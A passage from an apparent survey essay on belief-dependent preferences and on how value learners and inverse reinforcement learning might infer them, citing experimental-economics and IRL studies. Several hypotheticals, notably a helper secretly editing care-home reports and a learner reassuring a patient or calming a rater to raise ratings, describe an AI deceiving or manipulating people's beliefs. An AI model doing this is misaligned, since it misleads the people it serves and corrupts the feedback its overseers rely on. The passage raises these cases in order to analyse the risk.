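In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) separated promises from the expectations they create. In his experiment, 192 students in Jena chatted in pairs, and most promised to cooperate if they got the chance. A computer then made one member of each pair the dictator, with the same choice as B in the trust game but in euros. It also gave half of the dictators a new recipient. These dictators knew about the switch and could read their new recipient's earlier chat, but the recipients didn't know whether their partner had changed. A recipient who had received a promise therefore expected just as much from a new dictator as from the one who had made it.

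The table shows what happened when the dictator had made a promise. Vanberg measured beliefs on a five-point scale from 0 to 1.

| Recipient | Dictator's average second-order belief | Dictator cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| The person the dictator had promised | 0.80 | 73% |
| A new person with a promise from someone else | 0.76 | 54% |
| A new person with no promise | 0.62 | 52% |

Dictators were much more likely to keep their own promises than to honour someone else's, although they thought recipients expected almost the same in both cases. This is good evidence that people value keeping their word apart from any expectations it creates. The last two rows also count against guilt aversion, because dictators thought recipients who had received a promise expected more than those who had not, but treated both groups almost the same. This second comparison is weaker evidence, since only 56 decisions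 involved a dictator who had made a promise and a new recipient who had not received one.

Vanberg's design didn't vary expectations while holding the dictator's own promise fixed. Ederer and Stremitzer (2013) did this in *Promises and Expectations*, and found that promisors kept their promises more often when they thought the other person expected more. They suggest that people feel guilty about disappointing expectations mainly when they have made a promise. This would explain why Ellingsen and colleagues found no effect among dictators who had promised nothing, but not why Khalmetski and his co-authors found one.

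By 2020, some studies supported explanations based on guilt and others supported promise-keeping, and Battigalli and Dufwenberg described the debate as unresolved. The evidence supports a limited form of guilt aversion. Some people care about what others expect, especially if they invited the expectation, but there is little reason to think that everyone gives more whenever a stranger expects more. A learner that saw B keep a promise could not infer from that alone whether he cared about A's money, her expectations or keeping his word.

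### Reciprocity, disappointment, anger and social image

**Reciprocity** is a wish to be kind to people who are kind and unkind to people who are not. It depends on what one thinks the other person expected to happen, because the same act can be generous or selfish depending on what the person expected it to do. In models by Matthew Rabin, and by Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger, a person's kindness is the payoff she thinks she is giving someone, minus the average of the most and the least she thinks she could have given. In the trust game, A can give B $5 by staying out or an expected $(14 − 4q) by entering, where q is the probability she assigns to B cooperating. Her kindness in entering is therefore 4.5 − 2q, which is highest when she expects B to take everything.

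B's utility is his money plus θ times the product of the two players' kindness. B's kindness is 5 if he cooperates and −5 if he keeps the money. If θ is 0.1, B cooperates only if he thinks q was below 0.25, so higher expectations now make him less willing to cooperate. Charness and Dufwenberg point out that B would then have a reason to break a promise if A believed it, so reciprocity does not easily explain their results. *Guilt-Averse or Reciprocal?* (Engler, Kerschbamer and Page, 2016) tested whether studies of expectations conflict because guilt in some people and reciprocity in others cancel out, and found little evidence for this.

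**Disappointment** depends on one's own earlier expectations, including those about one's own choices. Suppose a woman can take $0.70 or bet on a coin toss that pays $2 or nothing, and her payoff is the money she gets minus any amount by which it falls short of what she expected. If she plans to take the money, she expects 0.70. Switching to the bet would give her an average of 1 − 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.65, so she takes the money. If she plans to bet, she expects 1. Betting then gives her an average of 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.50, while taking the money would give her 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, so she bets. She would therefore stick to either plan, though she would be better off planning to take the money. B's guilt formula also uses A's disappointment. If A dislikes being disappointed, low expectations spare her some pain, but she still gets no money and loses any pleasure she would have had in looking forward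 to it.

**Anger**, in a model by Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Alec Smith, starts from frustration, which is the amount by which the best result a person can still achieve falls short of what she initially expected. Suppose she can accept another player's offer or reject it and leave both with nothing. She expects a fair offer of $5 with probability 0.8 and a greedy offer of $1 otherwise, an average of $4.20. If the greedy offer arrives, the best she can still get is $1, so her frustration is 3.2. If she had been certain of a greedy offer, her frustration would be zero. She may blame whoever could have prevented the result, or whoever she thinks intended it. In this model, frustration makes her want to hurt the people she blames but doesn't reduce her own utility, so lowering her expectations would change what she does without sparing her any pain. Chiara Aina, Battigalli and Astrid Gamba found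 that people rejected greedy offers more often after receiving one than when they had to commit to an answer in advance, as one would expect if anger requires an actual disappointment.

**Social image** depends on what an observer believes after the act, whereas guilt depends on what someone expected before it. The observer can also be oneself, as in self-signaling. Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi asked people to roll a die in private and paid them the number they reported, except that a six paid nothing. Honest players would report each number about 17% of the time, but 35% reported a five and 25% reported a four. Martin Dufwenberg and Martin Dufwenberg Jr. explain partial lies, such as falsely reporting a four, by assuming that people dislike looking like cheats. If everyone were honest, a false five would arouse no suspicion, so people would lie. But if everyone reported a five,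 an observer would assume an average exaggeration of 2.5, and anyone who loses more than 2 for each point of suspected exaggeration would prefer to report a six and be paid nothing. In equilibrium, these people lie only some of the time or by less than the maximum. When Uri Gneezy and colleagues let an observer see the roll too, people moved towards either telling the truth or lying as much as they could.

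Concern about blame can reverse the effect of trust. In Charness and Dufwenberg's game, A learns only her own payoff, so if she gets nothing, she can't tell whether B kept the money or the die fell badly. Suppose B feels guilty only to the extent that A would blame him. If he thinks she is certain that he will cooperate, he can keep the money without feeling guilty, because she will attribute her loss to the die. Under the simple guilt formula, her certainty would give him the strongest reason to cooperate.

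In an experiment by Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes, dictators who had $10 to divide could instead leave with $9, in which case the other person got nothing and never learned that there had been anything to divide. About a third of the dictators left. They could have stayed and kept all $10 if they cared only about money, or shared it if they wanted the other person to have some. They gave up a dollar to keep the other person from expecting anything or thinking badly of them.

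## What a person's choices can reveal about the two kinds of reward

Giving up a dollar to leave quietly is an unusually revealing choice, because most choices fit a reward over world states and a reward over beliefs about equally well. A value learner given only a person's choices may therefore be unable to identify which kind of reward the person has.

### Why Ana declined the test

Suppose Ana's scan leaves an even chance that she has a disease, and a further test would show whether she does. The test is free but takes a morning, which lowers her reward by 0.05. If she has the disease, early treatment would add 0.2. Taking the test would therefore raise her expected reward by 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.05 if she cared only about her health, but she declines it.

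Three value learners each find an explanation.

| Explanation | Chance of disease, as Ana sees it | Worth of treatment if she has it | Average loss from knowing | Worth of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She cares little about her health | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0 | −0.02 |
| She wrongly thinks herself safe | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.03 |
| She dreads the answer | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.21 | −0.16 |

Full news causes the loss of 0.21 for someone whose peace of mind is √b, where b is now the probability she assigns to not having the disease.

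A learner that thinks Ana cares little about her health would stop raising the subject and help her with something else. One that thinks she has misjudged her risk would show her the evidence. One that thinks she dreads the answer would stop offering the test, and might look for a treatment she could have without hearing the result, or tell her that she is fine. If this last learner is wrong and Ana has misjudged her risk, she keeps a mistake she would have wanted corrected. Watching her decline the test a second time wouldn't help a learner choose between the three explanations, since they all predict it.

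One could try to learn what Ana believes by offering her bets. Suppose a bet costs her $10 if she is healthy, and she accepts it only if it pays at least $20 if she has the disease. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she puts her chance of having the disease at one in three. But if money would be worth half as much to her when ill, the same choice implies that she puts it at one in two. Economists call this problem state-dependent utility. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* argues that any complete solution needs preferences that extend beyond choices.

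### Two rewards that agree until someone edits the reports

Ruth's father lives in a care home abroad, and she knows how he is doing only from its weekly reports. She can choose between three homes for him.

| Home | Chance that he is content (p) | Ruth's belief (b) | Cost | Her reward, for any belief weight w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Better | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
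| Best | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Her reward has the same form as Ana's. As long as the reports are accurate, b equals p and w drops out, so she picks the better home whether she cares about her father's contentment or only about believing that he is content. If the prices changed, she would switch homes at the same prices for every w. Noisy reports don't change this if she understands the noise, because her belief is then right on average. In both cases, a learner could observe her choices for years without learning anything about w.

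Now suppose a helper can edit the reports without Ruth noticing. It could leave her father in the basic home and raise her belief to 0.95 at no cost. Her reward would be 0.50 if w is 0 and 0.95 if w is 1, and editing would give her a higher reward than the better home whenever w is above about 0.22. The helper's best act now depends on which kind of reward it maximizes for her. Ruth's choices still provide no evidence, because she doesn't know there is anything to choose.

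Caplin's 2011 lecture slides, *From Psychological to Perceptual Expected Utility Theory*, describe such cases using pairs of a belief and an outcome. In one example, a person believes two outcomes are equally likely when one actually has a probability of 0.9. She can't arrange this for herself, since knowing the true odds would change her belief. Caplin adds that it "may be strategically feasible", as it is for whoever edits Ruth's reports.

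In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer rewards from behaviour, Rawat and Rust (2026) show how general the problem is. By their count, with 10 states and 3 actions, a person's choice probabilities give 20 independent numbers, while her rewards, beliefs and discount factor together contain 321. Economists often close much of this gap by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. This is exactly the condition under which w has no effect on what Ruth does, so the assumption makes her reward easier to infer but hides the part of it that depends on her beliefs.

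Rawat and Rust also point out that rewards which fit equally well in one environment can predict different behaviour in another. Observing a person in two sufficiently different environments can therefore narrow down her reward. For Ruth, the second environment would have to allow false reports. But if she knew this, she would stop trusting the reports, and if she didn't, she would behave as before.

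### Simplicity does not settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why a learner can't identify the right explanation of a person's choices by preferring the simplest one that fits. They divide a person into a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns a reward into behaviour and contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. They assume that the learner already knows how she would act in every situation and how her environment works, so further observation can't help.

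Any reward fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. Ana might want nothing and have a planner that produces her actual behaviour whatever the reward. Or her reward might be 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, in which case she is perfectly rational and declines the test because she likes declining it.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner together. Any adequate program must contain enough information to produce Ana's behaviour, and these absurd explanations contain hardly anything else, so they are among the shortest. Reversing both the reward and the planner in a sensible explanation also gives another explanation of almost the same length. If Ana wants to be healthy and plans well, her behaviour fits equally well with wanting to be ill and planning as badly as possible.

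Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example does not depend on anyone being irrational. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting with great confidence, and Alice calls. She may want to win his money and believe he probably doesn't have the tens, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he does. These two rewards are exact opposites, but each fits her call when combined with a different belief about Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that the steps of her reasoning could show which reward is right, if an observer could tell what each step referred to.

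Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that the absurd explanations are short assumes a reasonable programming language, which they define only up to a constant that someone has to pick. They argue, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are longer, because such an explanation has to quantify many separate biases. They also don't claim that nobody can read other people's motives. People often agree about what others want, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share "normative assumptions" that they didn't learn from observation.

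Designers have to make such an assumption about beliefs. If they allow only world-state rewards, their learner will attribute every refusal like Ana's to indifference, error or some practical use of not knowing. If they allow any reward on beliefs, the learner can explain any mistake as something the person enjoys believing.

### What choices between tests leave out

Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?*, found that a person's choices between tests reveal surprisingly little about what she would like to believe. Their model assumes that she updates by Bayes' rule and chooses the test with the highest expected reward from the belief she ends up with. It also assumes that the observer knows how she would rank every possible test from every starting belief, which is far more data than anyone could collect.

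Compare Ana's √b with a second reward curve, √b − 2b, when the starting belief is 0.5.

| Reward from belief b | Certain she is ill | Certain she is healthy | No test | Conclusive test, on average | Loss from testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √b | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| √b − 2b | 0 | −1 | −0.29 | −0.50 | 0.21 |

A woman with the second curve would rather be certain that she is ill than certain that she is healthy, but she would make the same choice between any two tests as a woman with the first curve. A Bayesian's average belief after a test equals her belief before it, so the term −2b subtracts 1 on average whichever test she takes. Adding any other multiple of b would also leave her choices between tests unchanged.

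Choices between tests can therefore reveal how a reward curve bends, but not whether it slopes up or down. A helper deciding whether to reassure someone needs to know the slope. In Ana's original formula, the reward from beliefs is w · b, which is linear in b, so even a complete record of her choices between tests would not reveal w.

Eliaz and Spiegler also consider a patient who wants accurate tests when she is fairly sure that she is healthy and avoids them when she is fairly sure that she is ill. They prove that no reward curve in their model produces this pattern, even though it looks like a textbook case of dread. By adding a multiple of b and a constant, we can set the reward from certainty to 0 either way, so that a conclusive test always yields 0. Suppose that she prefers the conclusive test to all others when she is almost sure she is healthy. Another test would usually confirm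 that she is healthy and occasionally leave her with a belief of, say, 0.4. Since she likes that test no better than the conclusive one, her reward at 0.4 can't be above 0. The same argument applies to every other uncertain belief, so she never has a reason to avoid the conclusive test, however pessimistic she is.

Eil and Rao's participants seem to have behaved like this patient. But the result doesn't strictly contradict the model, because the optimists who paid for the truth and the pessimists who paid to avoid it were different people and may have had different reward curves.

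Eliaz and Spiegler think it more likely that people who care about their beliefs also fail to update them by Bayes' rule than that people are indifferent to their beliefs. In one of their examples, a person treats every test as conclusive, however unreliable it is. If Ana did this, with a starting belief of 0.5 and a reward of √b, she would be indifferent between no test and a test that came back clear 71% of the time. With √b − 2b, the figure would be 29%. Her choices would then reveal which way her reward slopes, because her beliefs after the test would no longer average to her starting belief.

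### Choosing what one will be able to choose

Salonia (2025), in *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences*, develops this idea into a method that he claims can jointly identify a person's starting beliefs, her tastes and how she distorts news. The method uses her choices between *contingent menus*, which give her a set of options later that depends on the state of the world. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, had already used such menus to separate beliefs from tastes for people unsure of what they would want later.

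Salonia's example is an investor deciding whether to open her banking app. If she does, her balance tells her something about the market and she can invest or withdraw. If she doesn't, she learns nothing and can do nothing. When the news is encouraging but inconclusive, she is tempted to read it as the news she would most like, and she knows this about herself. A menu M is then worth

U(M) = max [E(f) + α · E*(f)] − α · max E*(f),

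where both maxima run over the options f in the menu. E(f) is the expected utility of an option on an honest reading of the news, E*(f) is its expected utility on the wishful reading, and α is the strength of the temptation.

Suppose a cautious investment is worth 4 on the honest reading and 5 on the wishful one, a bold investment is worth 2 and 9 respectively, and α is 0.4. She chooses the cautious investment, because 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 6 is more than 2 + 0.4 × 9 = 5.6. But resisting the bold one takes effort, so the menu's value is reduced by 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, to 2.4. If the cautious investment were her only option, the terms in α would cancel and the menu would be worth 4. She would therefore give up as much as 1.6 to have an adviser remove the bold investment. The amount she would give up to have an option removed reveals α, and the kind of option she wants removed helps to reveal what she would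 like to believe.

Salonia proves that if a person's choices satisfy eight conditions, only one set of starting beliefs, tastes and distortions fits them, except that the choices don't determine the units of utility, or α when she has nothing to distort. One condition is that she feels no temptation when the honest and wishful readings of the news favour the same option. In the model, nobody can distort conclusive evidence, and the wishful reading depends only on which states the news has ruled out.

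In principle, the method needs a person's ranking of all contingent menus. Salonia sketches an experiment but does not run it. The method also requires people to foresee their own wishful thinking. Salonia cites evidence that most people with inconsistent plans are at least partly aware of the inconsistency, but Brunnermeier and Parker's optimists form their beliefs unconsciously and would see no reason to limit their own options. The method would not work for Ruth either, because she reads her reports accurately and, by Salonia's own account, identification depends on distorted updating. Eliaz and Spiegler's problem therefore remains for anyone who enjoys a belief without distorting it.

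### Choices that separate the two

Someone with a world-state reward has no reason to pay to get or avoid information that cannot change any action. If Ana pays $50 not to hear a test result that cannot change what she does, she either cares about her beliefs for their own sake or has misjudged what effect the result could have. Such information is rare outside a laboratory. Even a medical diagnosis, for example, affects decisions about work, savings and children. A payment also doesn't reveal her motive. If Ana pays to find out, she may expect to enjoy good news, or she may hate not knowing. A helper should tell her the truth, good or bad, if she hates not knowing, but might be tempted to tell her what she wants to hear if she is hoping to enjoy good news.

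Refusing news is ambiguous too. In a medical example by Caplin, the choice depends on whether hope is worth more to people who turn out ill or to people who turn out healthy. Suppose a patient believes she is healthy with probability b, and her reward is 0.7 + 0.3b if she is healthy and 0.5b if she is ill. At even odds, she averages 0.55 without news and 0.50 with full news, so she refuses it, even though each reward is linear in b. Indifference to news would not rule out a belief-dependent reward either, because a reward of w · b would also produce it.

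Choosing to improve an outcome one will never learn about is evidence of a reward defined over world states. Suppose the care home permanently stops sending reports, and Ruth still pays extra for her father's comfort. The wish to receive good reports can't explain this. But she may be paying to believe, at that moment, that he will be comfortable. Salonia describes a donor who gets a warm glow from what she expects a stranger to receive. This donor would give even if she never heard what happened, so her gift looks the same as one from someone who cares about the stranger.

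To separate these motives, a learner would have to hold Ruth's belief fixed and change only the outcome. It could ask whether she would want her father moved to the better home if she would always believe he was in the basic one. As Caplin's pairs show, she can't knowingly make that choice, so the learner has to rely on her answer to a hypothetical question.

People also pay to keep future options closed or unseen, as when an investor hires a manager and asks for no statements. If her reward depended only on world states, her tastes were consistent and she reasoned soundly, she could only gain from seeing her options, apart from the time it takes. But a dieter who locks away a cake also gives up an option, possibly for reasons unrelated to her beliefs. Someone might also restrict herself because she overreacts to all news, pleasant or not. In Salonia's model, an investor wants protection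 only when the news allows a more flattering reading that would change what she does, so a learner can check whether she asks for it only in those cases. The learner can also offer her statements while the manager keeps making the decisions. If she accepts them, she was probably worried about acting on the news, but if she still refuses, she may dislike what she could learn.

Two further offers would distinguish between the explanations for Ana's refusal. A helper could show her evidence that her risk is 0.5 and offer the test again. Or a doctor could offer to run the test without telling her the result and give her a course of pills that would contain medicine only if she had the disease.

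| Explanation | Takes the test after seeing the evidence | Accepts the sealed result and the pills |
|---|---|---|
| She cares little about her health | No | No |
| She wrongly thinks herself safe | Yes | No |
| She dreads the answer | No | Yes |

If Ana dreads the answer, the pills are worth 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.05 to her, because she gets the benefit of treatment without the loss from knowing. If she accepts them, she probably cares about her health as well as her peace of mind, though she might only want to believe that she is being treated. Neither offer shows how much false reassurance would be worth to her, because in both cases she knows the odds.

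## Estimating belief-dependent rewards from behaviour

A learner can't fully explain Ana's behaviour from any single offer, but it can combine many imperfect clues if it has a model of how beliefs affect choices. In most such models, the state describes only the world. To allow for a belief-dependent reward, a designer adds the person's belief b to the world state s, so that each state becomes a pair (s, b). In one such state, Ana is ill and gives herself a 0.5 chance of being well. A test result changes only b, while a treatment she knows about can change both.

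The reward then has a part for each:

R(s, b) = (1 − w) · r(s) + w · g(b),

where r is the reward from the world, g is the reward from the belief, and w is her belief weight. The learner also needs a rule for predicting choices. Under the usual one, she picks an action a with probability

Pr(a) = exp(λ · Q(a)) / Σ exp(λ · Q(a′)), summed over the actions a′ open to her.

Q(a) is the total reward she can expect if she picks a, and λ measures how reliably she picks the better option. If λ is 0 she picks at random, and if it is very large she almost always picks the best.

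Rawat and Rust point out that economists and computer scientists use the same formula but explain its randomness differently. Economists assume the person has reasons that the observer can't see, while computer scientists often assume she has a direct preference for mixing her actions. The economists' explanation suits this problem better because the unseen reasons might include the person's feelings about what she believes.

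After each choice, the learner updates the probability of each hypothesis about w by Bayes' rule.

### Updating on one refusal

Suppose a clinic offers Ana a free, conclusive test for a condition that nobody can treat, and the result wouldn't change anything she does. She puts her chance of not having the condition at 0.5. The learner assigns equal prior probability to two hypotheses, w = 0 and w = 0.5. It assumes g(b) = √b and λ = 10.

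The test can't affect Ana's health, so the world part of her reward is the same whether or not she takes it. The belief part, √b, is about 0.207 lower on average if she takes it. If w is 0.5, taking the test lowers her expected reward by half of that, about 0.104, so she refuses it.

| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Loss from the test | Probability of refusing | Probability after the refusal |
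|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| w = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

One refusal raises the probability of w = 0.5 from 0.5 to about 0.60, and refusing five unrelated tests of this kind would raise it to about 0.88. A larger λ would make a single refusal only slightly stronger evidence. Even if Ana never made a mistake, one refusal couldn't raise the probability above two thirds, because someone who doesn't care either way refuses half the time.

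The learner's conclusions depend heavily on the designer's assumptions. If g were linear, the learner could infer nothing about w from Ana's refusal. Choices between tests also don't show whether a reward rises or falls with b, so the conclusion that Ana would welcome reassurance depends on the designer having chosen a rising curve.

Leaving a drawback out of the model can do more damage. Suppose Ana's w is 0, but she refuses 73% of tests because appointments are a nuisance that lowers her reward by 0.1. A learner that ignores the nuisance predicts that she will refuse 50% of tests if w is 0 and 74% if w is 0.5, so observing more of her choices makes it assign more probability to 0.5, the wrong value. The designer could add a term for the nuisance, but the learner would still need to observe Ana's choices in cases that separate her two possible reasons for refusing, such as tests she can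 take at home or appointments that reveal nothing.

### Reputation in a televised game

Researchers have used this procedure for particular belief-dependent motives. Any model that predicts choices from a motive can also be used to infer the motive from the choices. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), which presents a Bayesian model of how people learn what others value, makes this point about reciprocity. However, the model's own utility function uses literal payoffs, and the paper leaves forecasts of other people's choices to future work.

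Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, estimated rewards that depend on reputation. They modelled the final round of the British game show *Golden Balls*, in which two players each secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player gets everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would always steal, but players on the show split about half the time.

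In the model, each player has six preference weights. Three concern the outcome: money, a dislike of getting more than the other player, and a dislike of getting less. The other three concern what the audience will infer about those preferences. For money, the reputation term is

−k · ν(E[m | a] · pot),

where m is the player's weight on money, E[m | a] is the weight that others would infer from his choice a, and k measures how much he minds looking greedy. The function ν is roughly a logarithm, so extra dollars matter less and less. Stealing leads the audience to infer a higher m, which lowers the utility of a player with a high k. This is a reward on other people's beliefs, and the model works out those beliefs by asking what a rational observer would conclude from each choice.

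People recruited online read scenarios that the researchers based on the range of pots and choices on the show. After seeing one choice, they judged what the player wanted and what he expected his opponent to do. The model's inferences were very similar to their judgments. In both, a player who split was taken to care less about money and more about not looking greedy, while one who stole was taken to care more about looking like a strong competitor.

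Other observers predicted how strongly players would feel each of 20 emotions, including guilt, envy and relief. Houlihan and colleagues used data from 554 people to fit the model's link to emotions, then tested it on 1,512 more. Its agreement with the observers was 0.854, where 1 is perfect. Agreement fell to 0.762 when the model left out what a player's choice revealed about him, and to 0.663 when it included only money. The money-only version left out fairness and comparisons with what might have happened as well as reputation, so its lower score doesn't show how much reputation contributed.

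One choice between two acts can't determine six weights and a belief about the opponent. The model's conclusions therefore depend heavily on its starting probabilities, which the researchers fitted to data. The results also show agreement with observers, who may misjudge the players. Houlihan and colleagues say they are modelling people's intuitive theory of emotion, not testing whether that theory is right. A learner built this way could reproduce common opinions about why people split, including mistaken ones.

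Emotional reactions might give a learner evidence that choices don't. Houlihan and colleagues describe a model by Wu and colleagues that infers a person's preferences and beliefs from reactions to an event. If someone smiles at the outcome, she probably wanted it, and if her eyes widen, she probably didn't expect it. But a learner can't tell from a smile alone what kind of reward a person has. A woman who hears that she is healthy may smile because she values her health, no longer having to worry, or both.

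### The price of guilt

Bellemare, Sebald and Strobel (2010), in *Measuring the Willingness to Pay to Avoid Guilt*, measured the strength of a belief-dependent motive. A large, representative sample of the Dutch population played a game in which one person made a proposal and another responded. To estimate how much responders disliked letting proposers down, the researchers needed to know what responders thought the proposers expected. In one set of models they assumed that these second-order beliefs matched how people actually chose, and in another they used the beliefs that participants stated.

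Across the models, responders would pay between €0.40 and €0.80 to avoid letting a proposer down by €1. In the guilt formula from Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game, this means θ is between 0.4 and 0.8. The difference between these values affects what player B does in that game. At 0.8, he cooperates if he thinks A gave cooperation a probability above 0.5, but at 0.4 he never prefers to cooperate.

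The false consensus effect can make guilt look stronger than it is when estimates rely on stated beliefs. Bellemare and colleagues found that ignoring the correlation between people's preferences and their stated beliefs doubled the estimated strength of guilt. A value learner that infers rewards from people's stated beliefs and behaviour could make the same error.

These estimates describe a population, but a helper usually needs to know about one person. The study found no evidence that willingness to pay varied with observable socio-economic characteristics, so a learner couldn't use these characteristics to guess an individual's θ.

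### Ratings from a person with a hidden state

Some work on learning from human feedback gives the evaluator a hidden internal state that affects her judgments. Suppose she rates an assistant's reply 0.8 when calm and 0.5 when worried. A model with a hidden state can fit both ratings, but the difference has several possible explanations. Worry might make her a harsher judge, the reply might be less useful to a worried person, or she might just dislike being worried.

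Only her dislike of worry would be a belief-dependent reward. But if the learner treats the rating itself as her reward, it gains 0.3 by calming her, whichever explanation is right. The hidden state helps the learner predict her ratings, but the designer still has to decide which rating changes count as changes in her reward.

### Mistaking prospects for rewards

When people compare two short clips of a machine's behaviour, a standard learner assumes they consider only the rewards within each clip. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) argue that people also think about what will happen after the clip ends.

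In one example, a robot has to reach a treasure on a grid as quickly as possible, and each step gives a reward of −1. Clip A shows one step to the left, away from the treasure, and clip B shows two steps towards it. A standard learner counts only the rewards within each clip, −1 for A and −2 for B, so it predicts that people will prefer A. Most people would prefer B, unless they thought the grid wrapped around, so that a robot leaving on the left would reappear on the right.

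Marklund and Van Roy therefore score a clip by its *bootstrapped return*, which is

Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T),

where the sum runs over the steps in the clip, s_T is the state at the end, and V is the future reward the person expects from there. Suppose she expects 7 more after B. After A, she expects 9 more if she thinks the grid wraps around and 2 if she thinks the left side is a dead end. B then scores 5, while A scores 8 or 1 depending on her belief.

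The learner estimates r and V together, and can tell them apart because r counts at every step, while V counts only where a clip ends. If the person wrongly thinks the grid wraps around, the learner can attribute her choice to a high V on the left and still infer that she wants the treasure. An earlier method by Knox and colleagues scores each move against the best possible one. Under that method, a learner that assumed she knew the layout would infer a large reward on the left side of the grid.

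Marklund and Van Roy prove that their approach finds the right reward function if some reward function describes the person's preferences over entire futures and she ranks clips by the futures she imagines will follow them. The imagined futures can be wrong, but she must believe that the effect of any clip eventually fades. This last condition suits a robot on a grid better than a patient facing a fatal illness.

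Ignoring V can have severe consequences, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show with an environment that has only three states:

- In the *common state*, the reward is 0. The agent can stay or try to move on, but an attempt succeeds only with a small probability ε.
- At the *instrumental goal*, the reward is −1. The agent can stay or move on to the terminal goal.
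- At the *terminal goal*, the reward is a large number M, and the agent then returns to the common state.

If M is 100 and ε is 0.01, an agent that always moves on needs 102 steps on average to complete a round and earns 100 − 1 = 99. Suppose the learner gets every reward right except at the instrumental goal, where it infers M/20 = 5 instead of −1.

| What the agent does | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
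|---|---|---|
| Always moves on | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stays at the instrumental goal | −1 | 5 |

An agent that maximises the learned reward goes to the instrumental goal and never leaves, which gives the person the lowest possible average reward. Marklund and colleagues define conflation more generally as learning a mixture (1 − β) · r + β · V, where V now measures how good the future is from each state compared with the average. With the numbers above, the agent gets stuck at the instrumental goal once β exceeds about 0.02.

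The standard method can produce far more conflation than that. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the learned reward is V plus a constant if people compare single steps from the same starting state with the future in mind but the learner assumes they consider only present rewards. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of r and V. The proof that slight conflation is disastrous covers only the three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some useful but unpleasant state is easy to stay in.

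### When a belief is a means

The same confusion can arise about beliefs. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, writes the total value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x), summed over the other outcomes x that o affects.

r(o) is how much the person values o in itself, and Impact measures how much o adds to her prospects through x, given her own view of how the world works. In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine because she doesn't want the flu. Being vaccinated has no intrinsic value for her, but a learner that observes the injection might assign it some.

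Now let o be a belief, such as a job candidate's confidence. Suppose feeling confident raises her chance of getting the job from 0.4 to 0.6, and the job is worth 10 to her. Confidence is then worth 2 to her as a means of getting the job. If she will pay up to 2 for a coach's encouragement, a learner whose model has no link between confidence and the job will conclude that she values confidence for its own sake at 2. It might keep encouraging her after the employer has hired someone else, or praise her in a way that makes her stop preparing. The learner could test its conclusion by offering encouragement after the employer has decided but before she hears the decision. If she no longer wants it, she probably valued confidence for its effect on the interview.

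A learner can also make the opposite mistake of removing a real reward. The mixture (1 − β) · r + β · V resembles Ana's formula, with β in place of w, because V measures a person's prospects. Someone who savors the future gets a reward from good prospects before they come true, so a learner designed to remove all of V would remove that reward too.

But attaching the reward to the state would still be wrong. In the three-state example, a person might enjoy reaching the instrumental goal because she expects the terminal goal to come next. If the agent stayed at the instrumental goal, she would eventually stop expecting the terminal goal and her pleasure would end, but the learned reward would still be 5 per step. A reward on her belief would fall as she stopped expecting the terminal goal, unless the agent found a way to keep her expecting it.

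### What current methods recover

Rawat and Rust's review, published in August 2026, describes no deployed learner that fits a general belief term. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million trips to estimate a reward function with 360 million parameters, improving the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. The reward reflects how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. If a driver takes a longer road because she feels safer on it, such a learner cannot separate her peace of mind from her actual safety.

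Some methods recover mistaken beliefs, usually by treating the reward as known. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that estimates what servers believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. The researchers could estimate these beliefs because they assumed a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Methods that estimate an unknown reward tend to assume rational expectations, and those that learn directly from recorded sequences of events, without estimating how the world works, do so implicitly. Bayesian models of how people read one another allow for both false beliefs and unknown preferences, but they treat the beliefs as guides to action.

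The closest thing to a belief term in the review is a cost of information. Hoiles and colleagues studied commenting on YouTube and modelled people who decide how much attention to give before they act. Their method estimates the reward and the cost of attention together. But that cost represents the effort of finding something out, whether the news is good or bad, so the model could explain Ana's refusal only as a wish to avoid effort.

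Lee and colleagues (2026) came close to measuring anticipation in a study of readers of serialised fiction, who decide after each episode whether to continue. They separated the immediate reward of reading an episode from the expected value of the rest of the story by assuming that quitting has a reward of zero. Their model has no separate term for what a reader believes will happen next, so her enjoyment of suspense would presumably count towards the immediate reward, together with her enjoyment of the prose.

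## What an informant who cares about feelings tells and withholds

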